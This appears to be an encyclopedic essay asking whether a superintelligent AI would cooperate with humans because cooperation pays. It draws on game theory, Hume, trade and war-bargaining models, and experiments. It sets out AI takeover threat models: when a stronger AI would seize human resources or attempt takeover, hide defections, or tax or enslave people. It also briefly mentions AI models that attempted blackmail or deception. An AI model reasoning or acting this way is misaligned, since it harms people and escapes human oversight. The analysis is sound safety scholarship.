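# Would a superintelligent AI cooperate with humans because cooperation pays?

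## The claim that intelligence leads to cooperation, and the reply to it

A superintelligent AI is a hypothetical system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Much of the research on keeping such a system safe is about how to give it goals that humans could live with. Some people think the worry is overdone. They argue that cooperation helps an agent reach almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent AI would treat humans well out of self-interest. The argument draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and on two histories for general readers, Robert Wright's *Nonzero* (1999) and Steven Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). The main reply comes from David Hume, who held in the section "Of Justice" of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that justice puts no restraint on people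 in their dealings with creatures too weak to resist them.

Spelled out, the argument for cooperation runs like this:

1. Many interactions are non-zero-sum: both sides can gain, or both can lose, so one side's win need not be the other's loss.
2. The more intelligent an agent is, the better it recognises such interactions and foresees what it would lose by spoiling them.
3. A more intelligent agent therefore cooperates more, whatever its goals, because cooperating serves them.
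4. A superintelligent AI would therefore cooperate with humans.

In step 3, the agent cooperates instrumentally, because doing so serves its own goals. A benevolent agent cares about the other party's welfare for its own sake. Immanuel Kant gave the example of a shopkeeper who charges a child the same price as everyone else. If he does it to protect his reputation, that motive keeps him from overcharging the child only while other customers are watching.

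*Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an essay on an internet forum, raises the possibility of "cooperative instrumental convergence". The phrase adapts the idea in Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. Cooperation with humans might be another such goal, because many strategic tasks require coordination. The AI researcher Mark Waser went further and argued that sufficiently intelligent minds will become cooperative and altruistic for game-theoretic reasons. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a catalogue of objections to worrying about AI, includes a looser argument from history, that humans grew kinder and less violent as they advanced and that superintelligent machines will be kinder still.

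*AI Risk Skepticism* answers that view with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If the thesis is true, an intelligent machine need not be kind. However, the thesis does not refute the four steps, because they make no assumption about final goals. An AI that cared only about computing digits of pi could still find it worthwhile to trade with the people who run the power stations.

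### What Wright and Pinker argued

Wright's *Nonzero* is about the direction of history. Publishers Weekly's review describes non-zero-sumness as the force that, in his account, has driven history since the beginnings of life and made societies more complex. Technology drives much of this change. Shoshone families in the North American Great Basin could gather most of their food alone, but a rabbit drive took a net hundreds of feet long and a crowd to chase the rabbits into it, so families with little other government worked for a while under a "rabbit boss". Writing, money and roads made further joint gains possible, and the societies that organised themselves to collect those gains outgrew or absorbed the ones that didn't. Each time, the parties had to be able to communicate and to trust each other not to cheat. Wright expected the process to continue, leading to cooperation "on a planetary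 scale", as The Wilson Quarterly's *Evolution's Hidden Purpose* puts it.

In this account, competition between societies matters at least as much as foresight, and the partners need one another at every stage. In a 2007 lecture, Pinker quoted Wright's remark that one reason not to bomb the Japanese was that "they built my minivan". That reason holds only as long as the Japanese are the ones building the minivans.

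Pinker gives intelligence a larger part. He proposes what he calls the escalator of reason as one cause of a long decline in violence, and he describes two ways that reasoning leads to peace. In the first, which is a moral argument about impartiality, a person who argues with others comes to see that "I am me and you are not" gives no one else a reason to put that person's interests first. In the second, which is game-theoretic, people work out that fighting leaves both sides worse off and begin to treat violence as a problem to solve. Only the second supports the four steps, which need no moral premise. Pinker also attaches conditions to the power of reason. The reasoners must care about their own well-being and live among other agents who can affect it and can follow their reasoning.

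In Pinker's own illustration, the "Pacifist's Dilemma", the result depends heavily on the numbers. Two peaceful neighbours get 5 points each. An aggressor who attacks a peaceful neighbour gets 10 and the victim loses 100, while in a war each side loses 50. Attack is tempting because 10 is more than 5. Pinker then lets the neighbours trade, which adds 100 points to what each gets from peace. Peace is now worth 105 and attack still 10, so the temptation disappears. Any gain from trade above 5 would have been enough. With a gain of 2, however, peace would be worth 7 and attack would still be worth 10. The 50 points lost in war deter only an attacker whose victim can fight back.

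Neither man seems to have drawn the conclusion about AI. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) Pinker argues that people who fear a machine takeover confuse intelligence with motivation. He writes that intelligence is the ability to find means to an end, and that humans got the urge to dominate from natural selection, so a designed system need not have it. He also trusts engineers to test what they build. This is a case for optimism, but it does not rest on humans being worth trading with, and by the same reasoning intelligence would not bring a wish to be kind.

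Wright is openly alarmed about AI. His book *The God Test* (June 2026) presents AI as the climax of a process that began with the origin of life. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026), a blog review, says one of the book's aims is to give a better warning than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is well known for predicting AI catastrophe, has managed to give. Publishers Weekly's review quotes Wright's view that present decisions could lead to "irreversible dystopia, even catastrophe" or to a much better world, and mentions his examples of AI models that attempted blackmail or deceived people to reach a goal. George Scialabba (2026) sees an argument similar to that of *Nonzero* behind the new book. But the cooperation Wright calls for is among humans. In Rozenshtein and Wright (2026), a *Scaling Laws* podcast conversation about the book, the remedies are new forms of international governance and a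 wider moral perspective. Wright argues that nations share an interest in avoiding an AI disaster and could all lose by racing one another. He would have less need to call for governance if he expected superintelligence to become cooperative by itself.

### Why cooperation can pay

That an interaction is non-zero-sum does not make cooperation the best choice for either side. The standard demonstration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. With the usual payoffs, A's first and B's second:

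| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. More intelligence doesn't help players who meet once, cannot make binding promises and care only about their own points, because it only makes them more certain of this reasoning.

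Repetition changes this. In a repeated game the same players meet again and again, so each can reward or punish what the other did before. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next round compared with this one. Suppose both players follow a simple rule: cooperate until the other defects, then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates collects

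3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

A player who defects today collects 5 now and 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, and so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Steady cooperation is worth 30 points and defection 14 at a discount factor of 0.9, but at 0.2 cooperation is worth 3.75 and defection 5.25. The threat of permanent defection is credible because once one player has switched to it, the other can do no better than defect too.

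The claim is right that two selfish players can keep cooperating indefinitely. But the discount factor depends on the chance of another round as well as on patience, so even a perfectly patient AI would have a low discount factor towards humans if it expected to stop needing them next year. And if both players know which round is the last, both will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. That leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round.

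Retaliation also requires that the victim notice the defection and trace it. A defector gains 2 points today (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 points in each later round (1 instead of 3). If humans catch each defection only with probability q, the expected later loss shrinks to 2q a round, and the threshold rises to 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5 when they catch every defection and 0.8 when they catch one in four. Step 2 relies on superior intelligence to reveal the gains from cooperation, but that intelligence would presumably also help an AI hide what it did, which may weaken the penalty for cheating.

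Even above the threshold, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Mutual defection in every round is also an equilibrium at any discount factor, because neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, use "cooperation" to mean the process by which agents who depend on one another settle on one equilibrium among several. They contend that present methods train AI to treat the world as a fixed, external source of feedback, and that even a superb task solver trained this way will probably be bad at that process. Their argument is about research priorities and does not prove that capable systems cannot learn to cooperate. But it gives a reason to doubt the inference from step 2 to step 3, because an agent can see that a better equilibrium exists and still be unable to reach it with others.

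### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume gave both the claim and the reply within a few paragraphs. He argues that justice, by which he mainly means respect for property and promises, exists because it is useful. People with unlimited goods would never have thought of it, and people starving in a besieged city gain nothing by observing it. Between those extremes, the rules spread as they prove useful, first within a family, then among several families joined in one society, then between societies that deal with each other for mutual advantage. Hume's account, in which the boundaries of justice widen with the force of people's "mutual connexions", already outlines Wright's thesis.

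Three paragraphs earlier, Hume describes a case in which the rules of justice never start. He imagines rational creatures living among humans, so much weaker in body and mind that they could not resist or make humans feel their resentment. He thinks common humanity would oblige people to treat them gently, but justice would not apply, and the creatures could own nothing securely: "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions." In today's terms, humans would have decisive superiority, meaning enough power to dispossess the other side with negligible loss or risk to themselves. Although the creatures can reason, they cannot retaliate, so they cannot lower the stronger side's later payoffs, and no amount of patience gives that side a reason to hold back. In the AI version of the case, humans are in the creatures' position and the AI is the stronger side.

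Hume thought such cases exist. He wrote that humans are plainly in this position with regard to animals. Europeans had been tempted to imagine that they stood in the same position towards Native Americans, and this belief in their own superiority was evidently enough to make them throw off "all restraints of justice, and even of humanity". In his other example, the weaker side fared better. Men in many countries were strong enough to keep women in something like slavery, but women were commonly able to break up the men's alliance by influencing individual men. A party that would lose any fight may still have something the stronger side wants, or may find allies within it.

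The article *Hume on Resentment* points to a gap in Hume's reasoning. The weaker creatures can obey, give up possessions and resent their position, so they already have some social relations with their masters. Hume seems to assume that the conventions of justice will not cover these creatures because they took no part in making them. Powerful agents could in principle agree among themselves on rules that protect outsiders, as human legislatures have done for animals, but mutual advantage does not oblige them to.

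### Fox and Shulman's reply

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence* (2010), Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman considered three ways greater intelligence might lead an agent to treat humans better: the agent might see a direct advantage in doing so, form a lasting benevolent disposition, or come to value human welfare in itself. They judged each either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI unless its designers deliberately provided for it.

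The four steps describe cooperation that comes from direct advantage. In *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, Lincoln Cannon (2010) reported a talk in which Fox attributed this kind of benevolence to other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward. Humans may be unable to do this to a superintelligence. Fox's example was how humans treat horses.

A lasting disposition to cooperate looks more promising, because people do become trustworthy partly for gain and then stay that way when nobody is looking. *Benevolence*, an entry by Fox and others on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, lists the ordinary motives for such behaviour: getting an immediate return, earning a good reputation, showing others that one's kindness is sincere, and avoiding society's punishment for misconduct. All of these motives require partners whose opinion matters. Some people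 then come to value kindness for its own sake. Fox and his co-editors think this change unlikely in a very powerful AI, because replacing its goals would make its present ones less likely to be met. An AI devoted to computing digits of pi would expect to compute fewer digits if it came to care about people, so it would have reason to avoid the change.

Cannon agreed that engineers should build in benevolence rather than wait for it to emerge, but he doubted parts of the argument. He countered the example of horses with the growing influence of the animal rights movement. This is a fair point about human values, but animals have gained no new power to reward or punish anyone. Any protection the movement wins for them comes from what Hume called compassion and kindness, so it doesn't support the claim that cooperation pays. Cannon also questioned whether an AI would deserve to be called superintelligent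 if it destroyed the setting its goal depends on, such as the economy in which it was meant to make money. This objection applies only to goals that involve living people. Finally, he argued that natural minds have competing goals that shift with circumstances, so an AI's goals might shift too. That is possible, but it gives no reason to expect them to shift towards humans.

Fox's side overstates how much power humans need for an AI to gain from cooperating with them. The wiki entry makes benevolence useful to an AI only when humans have roughly equal power, but cooperation in a repeated game requires only that the stronger side expect to lose more later than it can grab now. A much weaker party can sometimes arrange that if it controls something the stronger side wants. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) assumes an AI that is misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than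 humans, and still finds conditions under which the AI takes only part of what people make, because people who can flee, or who produce no more than they need to live on, leave it little to steal.

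## What formal models say when one side is far stronger

A selfish player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperates because cheating costs it something later. With the payoffs from the last section, an AI that cheats gets 5 points at once and then only 1 a round, where it used to get 3. A stronger AI would lose less. If it had its own power stations and repair robots, it might still get 2 points a round after humans stopped cooperating. Write P for this payoff under punishment. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ) to the AI and cheating is worth 5 + δP/(1 − δ), so cooperation pays only if

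δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − P).

The discount factor required for cooperation is 0.5 when P, the AI's payoff without cooperation, is 1, and 0.67 when P is 2. When P reaches 3, the required discount factor is 1, and no amount of patience sustains cooperation because the AI does as well without humans as with them. If humans catch only one defection in four, the required discount factor when P is 2 rises from 0.67 to 0.89.

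The AI's overall capability does not appear in the formula, so multiplying all its payoffs by a thousand leaves the threshold unchanged. An AI far more capable than humans could therefore still have reason to cooperate, provided it would lose a large enough share of its income without human help.

### Trade

Economists have a well-known reason to expect some loss. A party has a comparative advantage in a product if it can make it at a lower cost in other goods forgone, even if the other party makes everything faster. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, illustrates this with two invented countries, each of which wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns:

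| Hours of work | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
| 30 of each, without trade | 26 | 50 |
| 30 of each, with trade | 25 | 45 |

Freedonia makes both hot dogs and buns faster than Sylvania does. But Freedonia gives up 2.25 buns for each hot dog it makes, while Sylvania gives up only 1.5. With trade, Freedonia makes 60 buns and 15 hot dogs in 25 hours, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs in 45 hours, and they swap 30 buns for 15 hot dogs. Each ends up with the 30 hot dogs and 30 buns it wanted. Compared with working alone, Freedonia saves one hour and Sylvania saves five, and these savings are their gains from trade.

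Yudkowsky wants to show how little this guarantees. The table compares trading with being left alone, and assumes that the Sylvanians own themselves, their land and their tools. Suppose instead that Freedonia could seize Sylvania's farmland with almost no labor, and that the extra land would cut its own work by a tenth, to 23.4 hours. Freedonia would then do better by seizing the land than by trading. The law of comparative advantage still holds in this case, but it doesn't cover seizure.

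The law of comparative advantage doesn't guarantee anyone a living. It implies that hiring the slower party is profitable at some wage, but that wage may not buy enough food. Horses could still pull things after cars and tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than the cost of their hay. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, notes that the number of horses and mules in the United States then fell by more than half. He also discusses the economics writer Noah Smith, who argues that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI did every task better, because the total amount of AI is limited. But Smith allows that if energy can be turned into more computing, it could be profitable to starve humans and use their energy to make more AI.

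A trading partner also has to offer a better deal than the alternatives. A superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up less than a billionth of the light by leaving a gap for Earth. Yudkowsky compares asking for this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would need a reason. Offering him a biscuit that he values at $77 would not be enough if he could buy the same biscuit elsewhere for less. In the same way, humans would have to produce more of what the AI values from Earth's sunlight than its own machines could. This argument applies only to an AI with no concern for humans. An AI with even slight concern might leave the gap, since it would lose so little light.

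Mohseni models an AI that doesn't care about humans and controls how much of a single stock of resources they get. The AI is fully productive if humans get enough to keep working, but only a fraction θ as productive if they get nothing, so θ measures its independence. Giving humans a share x leaves the AI with 1 − x at full productivity, while giving them nothing leaves it with everything at productivity θ. It prefers sharing only if 1 − x > θ, so x must be less than 1 − θ.

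An AI that is 70% as productive alone would therefore give up at most 30% of the resources. If humans need 10% to live as well as they did before AI, such a deal can suit both sides. An AI that is 95% as productive alone would give up at most 5%, leaving humans worse off than before AI even with a deal. Capability cancels out of this calculation too. Competition among AIs for human partners can raise the human share to at most 1 − θ. If an AI can get the same help from several groups of people, those groups undercut one another and lose most of the benefit.

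As Mohseni says, the model assumes that an AI's independence from humans grows with its capability. New tasks for humans might keep appearing, so the AI might always depend on them. But if an AI's robots could run the whole supply chain for its chips, θ would be close to 1, and trade alone would give the AI almost no reason to leave humans anything.

### Conflict

People with nothing to sell may still be able to do damage. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (Goldstein, 2025) uses a standard model of war in which two sides can divide a pot of resources peacefully or fight for all of it, destroying part of it in the process. If each side has an even chance of winning and war destroys 20% of the pot, each expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40% of the original pot, from fighting. Both sides therefore do better with any peaceful split that gives each more than 40%. The range of such splits, here between 40%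 and 60% for either side, is called the bargaining range.

If the AI has a 99% chance of victory and war would destroy only 1% of what is at stake, the AI expects about 98% (0.99 × 0.99) from fighting and will accept nothing less. Humans expect about 1% from fighting and can get at most about 2% from peace. A bargaining range still exists, since its width always equals the share that war would destroy, but nearly everything goes to the AI. Humans could accept such a deal and still be far worse off than before AI existed. Mohseni stresses that bargaining protects a party only from getting less than it would if the talks failed.

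The weaker side's bargaining position depends more on the damage it can do than on its odds of winning. If the AI had a 99% chance of victory but war destroyed 20% of the pot, humans could get up to about 21% of it. However, the same damage matters less as the AI grows more powerful. Losing a hundred data centres would cripple an AI that had two hundred but barely affect one that had a million. For this reason, Goldstein confines his analysis to AIs of roughly human-level power. He thinks models of strategic conflict don't apply to people stepping on anthills.

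Carl Shulman's 2010 paper *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks* considers the same choice from the AI's side, comparing the value of cooperating with the expected value of attempting a takeover. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one 0 and cooperation 60. The AI attacks if its chance of success is above 60%. If that chance were 99%, cooperation would have to be worth 99 to prevent an attack, so humans would have to offer the AI nearly as much as it could take.

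Even a wide bargaining range doesn't guarantee peace. Goldstein thinks humans and AIs are unusually likely to disagree about who would win, because AI abilities are hard to measure, and to distrust each other's promises, because AI power is growing. Suppose the two sides are dividing a pot that renews each year for three years. Today the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of each year's pot, but from next year the AI will have its 99% chance of winning and war will destroy only 1%. If humans fight now, they expect 0.4 pots a year, or 1.2 in all. If they make peace, they can get at most the whole pot this year and about 2% of it in each later year, or 1.04 in all. They do better by fighting, even though an even split every year would give each side 1.5. The AI would gain by promising that split, but nothing would make it keep the promise next year.

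### Contracts

In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) look for an arrangement that would make smaller promises credible. They propose that AIs be able to make contracts, own property and sue. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it. An AI that expects this has reason to attack first, and so do humans who expect it to attack.

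In an earlier draft, Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma with high stakes. Each side gets 3,000 points if they leave each other alone and 1,000 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5,000 and its victim gets nothing. A treaty against attacking would not help, because no court would survive the breach to enforce it. But a court could enforce a contract to swap some computing time for a new vaccine. If each swap is worth 3 points to each side, then after 1,667 swaps each has 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

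That sum counts every future swap in full. With discounting, an endless series of swaps is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If the parties trade daily, this is easy to meet, because it equals a discount factor of about 0.8 a year. If they trade once a year, it requires extraordinary patience. A stronger AI would also get more than 5,000 from attacking, and it would get less than 3 from each swap if it needed humans less.

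Salib and Goldstein accept this limit and intend their proposal for AIs of moderate power, a wide range around human level in which an AI has some chance of escaping human control but would risk a great deal in a war. More powerful systems, they write, "may simply not need anything from humans" and may face no risk in destroying them. In an interview with Filan (2025), *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib agreed that the prisoner's dilemma disappears once an AI has nothing to fear, because the AI then prefers even mutual conflict to peace. He and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will delay that point by keeping humans useful until long after AIs surpass them. The limits on trade described above apply to that hope, and the scheme also needs courts that can make a powerful AI pay.

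### Theft and taxation

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), the economist Henry Thompson imagines an AI that wants zinc to make paperclips. Humans own the zinc, and no court can intervene. He first assumes that humans can still punish theft themselves. If theft would hurt them more than punishing it would, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc.

He then makes the AI too strong to punish but gives it equally strong rivals. If it takes all the zinc, people move their mining to a rival's territory and never come back. It gains S from seizing everything once and then only s in each later period. If it takes a moderate amount, people stay and it gains T every period. This is the same comparison as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with S, T and s in place of 5, 3 and P, so restraint pays if

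δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

With S = 100, T = 40 and s = 10, the AI holds back if its discount factor is at least 60/90, or about 0.67. With s = 50, the threshold is 60/50, or 1.2, which no discount factor can reach. Thompson excludes this second case by assuming that T is larger than s, and his optimism depends heavily on that assumption. If the AI could run the mines with its own machines, it might earn more from them after driving the people away than it did by skimming.

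Thompson then removes the rivals, so people have nowhere else to go. They would still produce less if the AI took everything, so the same condition decides whether it seizes all they have or taxes them and leaves enough to keep them working. This lone AI never trades with people, because taxing them always brings in more than buying from them. Thompson calls it a rational autocrat and extends the reasoning to slavery, where the AI would provide food, healthcare and education to the extent that these raised output. Humans survive in this model, but few people who expect AI to cooperate with us mean this kind of arrangement.

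Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it could restore itself from backups and so would have no natural lifespan. But an AI could plan for a million years and still expect to need human miners for only ten. In a footnote, he argues that it would need them because of comparative advantage, since an AI with better uses for its computing power would leave zinc mining to humans.

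Thompson's last case is an AI that meets humans only once and so has no future income from them to protect. It takes any surplus they have already produced. People therefore produce only what they need to live on, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. Thompson takes this idea from a study of traders and bandits in Africa. The AI will pay in advance if its discount factor is at least I/E, where E is what trade is worth to it and I is what it gets by ignoring humans. If trade is worth 50 and ignoring humans is worth 30, the threshold is 0.6. If ignoring them is worth 50 or more, the AI never pays.

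When the AI is patient enough, humans get the full benefit of trade in this case, even though Thompson describes it as the bleakest. That is more than they keep under a lone AI that taxes them, because here they can refuse to work. Refusing would work only if humans held out together and the AI couldn't force them. Thompson raises the possibility of force when he discusses slavery.

He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient. His own formula shows that this is too hopeful, because even a perfectly patient AI would seize everything if it could earn as much from human resources without the humans.

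### Property rights among AIs

In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. They are responding to the hope that, if several AIs of similar strength needed rules to stop them from robbing one another, those rules would protect human property too. A farmer who takes eggs from his hens doesn't get a reputation as a thief, and his neighbours still do business with him. AIs might also be able to inspect one another's minds for honesty, or jointly build a new AI that both sides trust, and humans could not take part in such deals safely. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human ownership of most of the Earth to a city whose laws give most of the property to mice. They expect the city's human residents to change those laws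 eventually, though they can't say when.

Matthew Barnett, of the AI startup Mechanize, takes the opposite view. He argues that compromise usually beats war even between very unequal parties, because war wastes resources that both could use. He also expects AIs to develop within existing legal systems, holding property and making contracts under the same rules as people. The bargaining model supports his point about compromise, but a settlement that left humans with 2% would also be a compromise. In a vastly richer world, that 2% could be more than humans have today, but to keep it, humans would have to be able to destroy a similar share of that richer world.

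In *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024), Barnett adds that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees for cases where the AI can get what it wants without taking anything humans have. An AI with open-ended goals would still want land, energy and materials, and it could deprive people of these without violence by outbidding them.

Barnett's point about law is harder to dismiss. Salib and Goldstein observe that law coordinates millions of separate actors because each expects the others to follow it. Unlike hens, humans already legally own most of what AIs might want, under the same rules that would protect the AIs' first possessions. To exclude humans, the AIs would have to agree on a new rule and trust one another not to exclude anyone else. That could be difficult for many AIs with different goals. Agreement would be easier if they could read one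 another's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, and unnecessary if a single AI came to dominate. The law also needs someone to enforce it, and if AIs take over enforcement, human property will be safe only as long as the AIs care about people or still need them.

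## Experiments on intelligence, power and cooperation in people and AI models

The formal models assume that each side pursues its own payoff and calculates correctly how to get it, but real players may do neither. Experiments can show whether more intelligent players cooperate more, and how people and AI models behave when the other side can't punish them.

### More intelligent people with equal power

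Pinker supports his escalator of reason partly with work by the economist Garrett Jones (2008), who combined the results of 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments on thousands of students at American colleges between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for every 100 points higher their college's average score was on the SAT, an admissions test. But Jones compared colleges rather than individual students, and colleges with high scores also differ from the rest in wealth and much else.

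Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, avoided most of this problem by sorting students within one university. The students took a test of abstract reasoning and returned two days later to play for money against people with similar scores. The experimenters didn't tell them how the groups were formed. The study had 792 participants, including some in groups that were sorted by personality or left mixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 48 points and mutual defection gave each 25. If only one player defected, the defector got 50 and the other player 12. After every round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner.

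Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. By the end, the high scorers were cooperating 80% to 90% of the time and the low scorers about 40%. Much of the gap arose because low scorers more often defected right after a round of mutual cooperation, giving up a profitable arrangement for 2 extra points. The high scorers were no more lenient towards players who defected, and no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or made them feel nice. They seem to have cooperated for the payoff and to have been better at sticking to a plan. This supports the claim that intelligence leads to cooperation, at least among equals who expect to meet again.

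The advantage disappeared when the chance of another round was only 50%, and both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session. The repeated-game threshold doesn't explain this, because with these payoffs it is only (50 − 48)/(50 − 25) = 0.08. Opening with cooperation is risky because a player gets 12 instead of 25 if the partner defects, and higher intelligence didn't give people enough trust in their partners to take that risk. Cooperating until the partner defects beats constant defection only if enough partners do the same: about 16% when the chance of another round is 75%, and about 38% when it is 50%.

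Proto and colleagues found no significant difference in how often the two groups coordinated in two other games. In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but each needs the other to turn up. In the Battle of the Sexes, the players want to make matching choices but disagree about which match is better. High scorers started taking turns sooner in that game, but the groups earned about the same. Neither game rewards a player for breaking an arrangement that works, so there was no temptation that more intelligent players could resist better. When people play the prisoner's dilemma only once, the pattern reverses and more intelligent people cooperate less (*Intelligent people defect more in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma game*).

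In all these games the players had equal power, since each could hurt the other equally, and they didn't know how intelligent their partners were. In the mixed groups, not knowing seems to have done no harm and may have helped. Low scorers cooperated more as the session went on, and by the end they earned nearly as much as the high scorers, so there was no sign that the high scorers were exploiting them.

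A superintelligent AI would know that its human partners were less intelligent. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2024) tested how such knowledge affects cooperation between people. A hundred students played the same prisoner's dilemma, and some saw a graph showing their own test score and their partner's approximate score. Higher scorers who saw the graph cooperated in the opening round about 12 percentage points less often than higher scorers who didn't. The effect grew with the gap between the scores. Lower scorers earned about 2.3 points less in the opening round as a result.

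In a Battle of the Sexes with 170 other students, higher scorers who saw the graph insisted on their own favourite outcome about 6 percentage points more often. This changed when Lambrecht and colleagues cut the payoff for giving way from 25 points to 12. They suspect that the lower scorers then became less willing to give way and the higher scorers stopped insisting. In the prisoner's dilemma, the likely motive was doubt about whether the partner would understand the game. A superintelligent AI might have no such doubt, because it could predict human behaviour well, but it would then also know when humans were going to give in.

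### People with unequal power

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other can accept or veto it. After a veto, neither gets anything. Proposers offer 40% on average, according to a review of 37 studies that Affonso (2026) cites in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*. The dictator game removes the veto, so the receiver must take whatever the first player gives. In Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator experiments, dictators gave about 28% on average, and more than a third gave nothing.

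The two averages come from different experiments, so the gap of 12 percentage points is only a rough measure of the veto's effect. A dictator who cared only about money would give nothing, so the 28% must come from some other motive, such as concern for the receiver, a sense of fairness or a wish to look decent. These motives can be weak. Todd Cherry, Peter Frykblom and Jason Shogren (2002) had dictators earn the money by answering test questions, and made sure that even the experimenters couldn't tell who had given what. About 95% of the dictators then kept everything.

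So some people are generous to those who have no power over them, as Hume hoped people would be to the weaker creatures he imagined. An AI might be generous too, if its training gave it similar motives.

In *Social dilemmas among unequals*, Hauser, Hilbe and colleagues (2019) used a public goods game to study some of the many cases between having a veto and having no power at all. In each round, every player receives an income and decides how much of it to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the contributions and divide the pot equally. With two players and a multiplier of 1.6, each coin contributed returns 0.8 coins to the contributor and gives 0.8 to the other player.

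Suppose that a rich player with income e₁ and a poor player with income e₂ both contribute everything, and that each will stop for good if the other holds back. By holding back, the rich player saves 0.2e₁ in every round, but from the next round on loses the 0.8e₂ that the poor player's contributions were bringing in. The rich player therefore keeps contributing only if δ × 0.8e₂ ≥ 0.2e₁, which gives

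δ ≥ e₁/(4e₂).

With equal incomes, the patience threshold for cooperation is 0.25. It rises to 0.75 if the rich player has three times the income of the poor one, and beyond four times the income no amount of patience is enough. Hauser and colleagues prove more generally that cooperation is impossible when one player has nearly all the income, because the poor player has too little to withhold.

The result changes if the rich player is also more productive. If the experimenters multiply the rich player's contributions by 1.9 and the poor player's by 1.3, each coin the rich player contributes costs them only 0.05. When the rich player has three times the poor player's income, the threshold drops to about 0.23. The limit on inequality rises to 13 times the poor player's income. If the poor player is the more productive one instead, the threshold at three times the income is above 1.

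Hauser and colleagues tested these milder kinds of inequality online. Pairs gained most when the richer player was also more productive, and cooperation soon broke down when the poorer player was more productive. *The dynamics of cooperation in asymmetric public goods games* (Wang, Hilbe and Zhang, 2026) repeated the experiment in person with 550 people. Pairs contributed about 70% of their income when the richer player was more productive, which was roughly the same as equal pairs. They contributed about 55% when the poorer player was more productive. Another 554 people played a game that paid a fixed reward only if contributions reached a threshold. In that game, unequal incomes lowered total payoffs whichever player was more productive, and the players may have disagreed about how much each should give.

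This result may not apply to a superintelligent AI, even though such an AI would probably be both richer and more productive than humans. The experimenters force the rich player to share the pot equally, whereas a powerful AI could invest in projects that benefit only itself, or team up with other AIs. People already do something similar when they can choose partners. *Partner choice and cooperation in social dilemmas can increase resource inequality* notes that they select partners by wealth and productivity as well as by willingness to cooperate. Players in these experiments also couldn't take each other's income.

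### AI models

Affonso had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The models played against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. They made 826,990 decisions. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For comparison, people who play the prisoner's dilemma once cooperate about 37% of the time.

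Differences in strategic skill do not seem to explain why some models cooperated more than others. The models differed far less in skill than in cooperation. They scored between 0.54 and 0.90 on strategic depth and between 0.62 and 0.85 on coordination, with no clear pattern by developer. A model's developer predicted how much it cooperated better than its size, generation or reasoning ability did, which Affonso attributes to differences in training.

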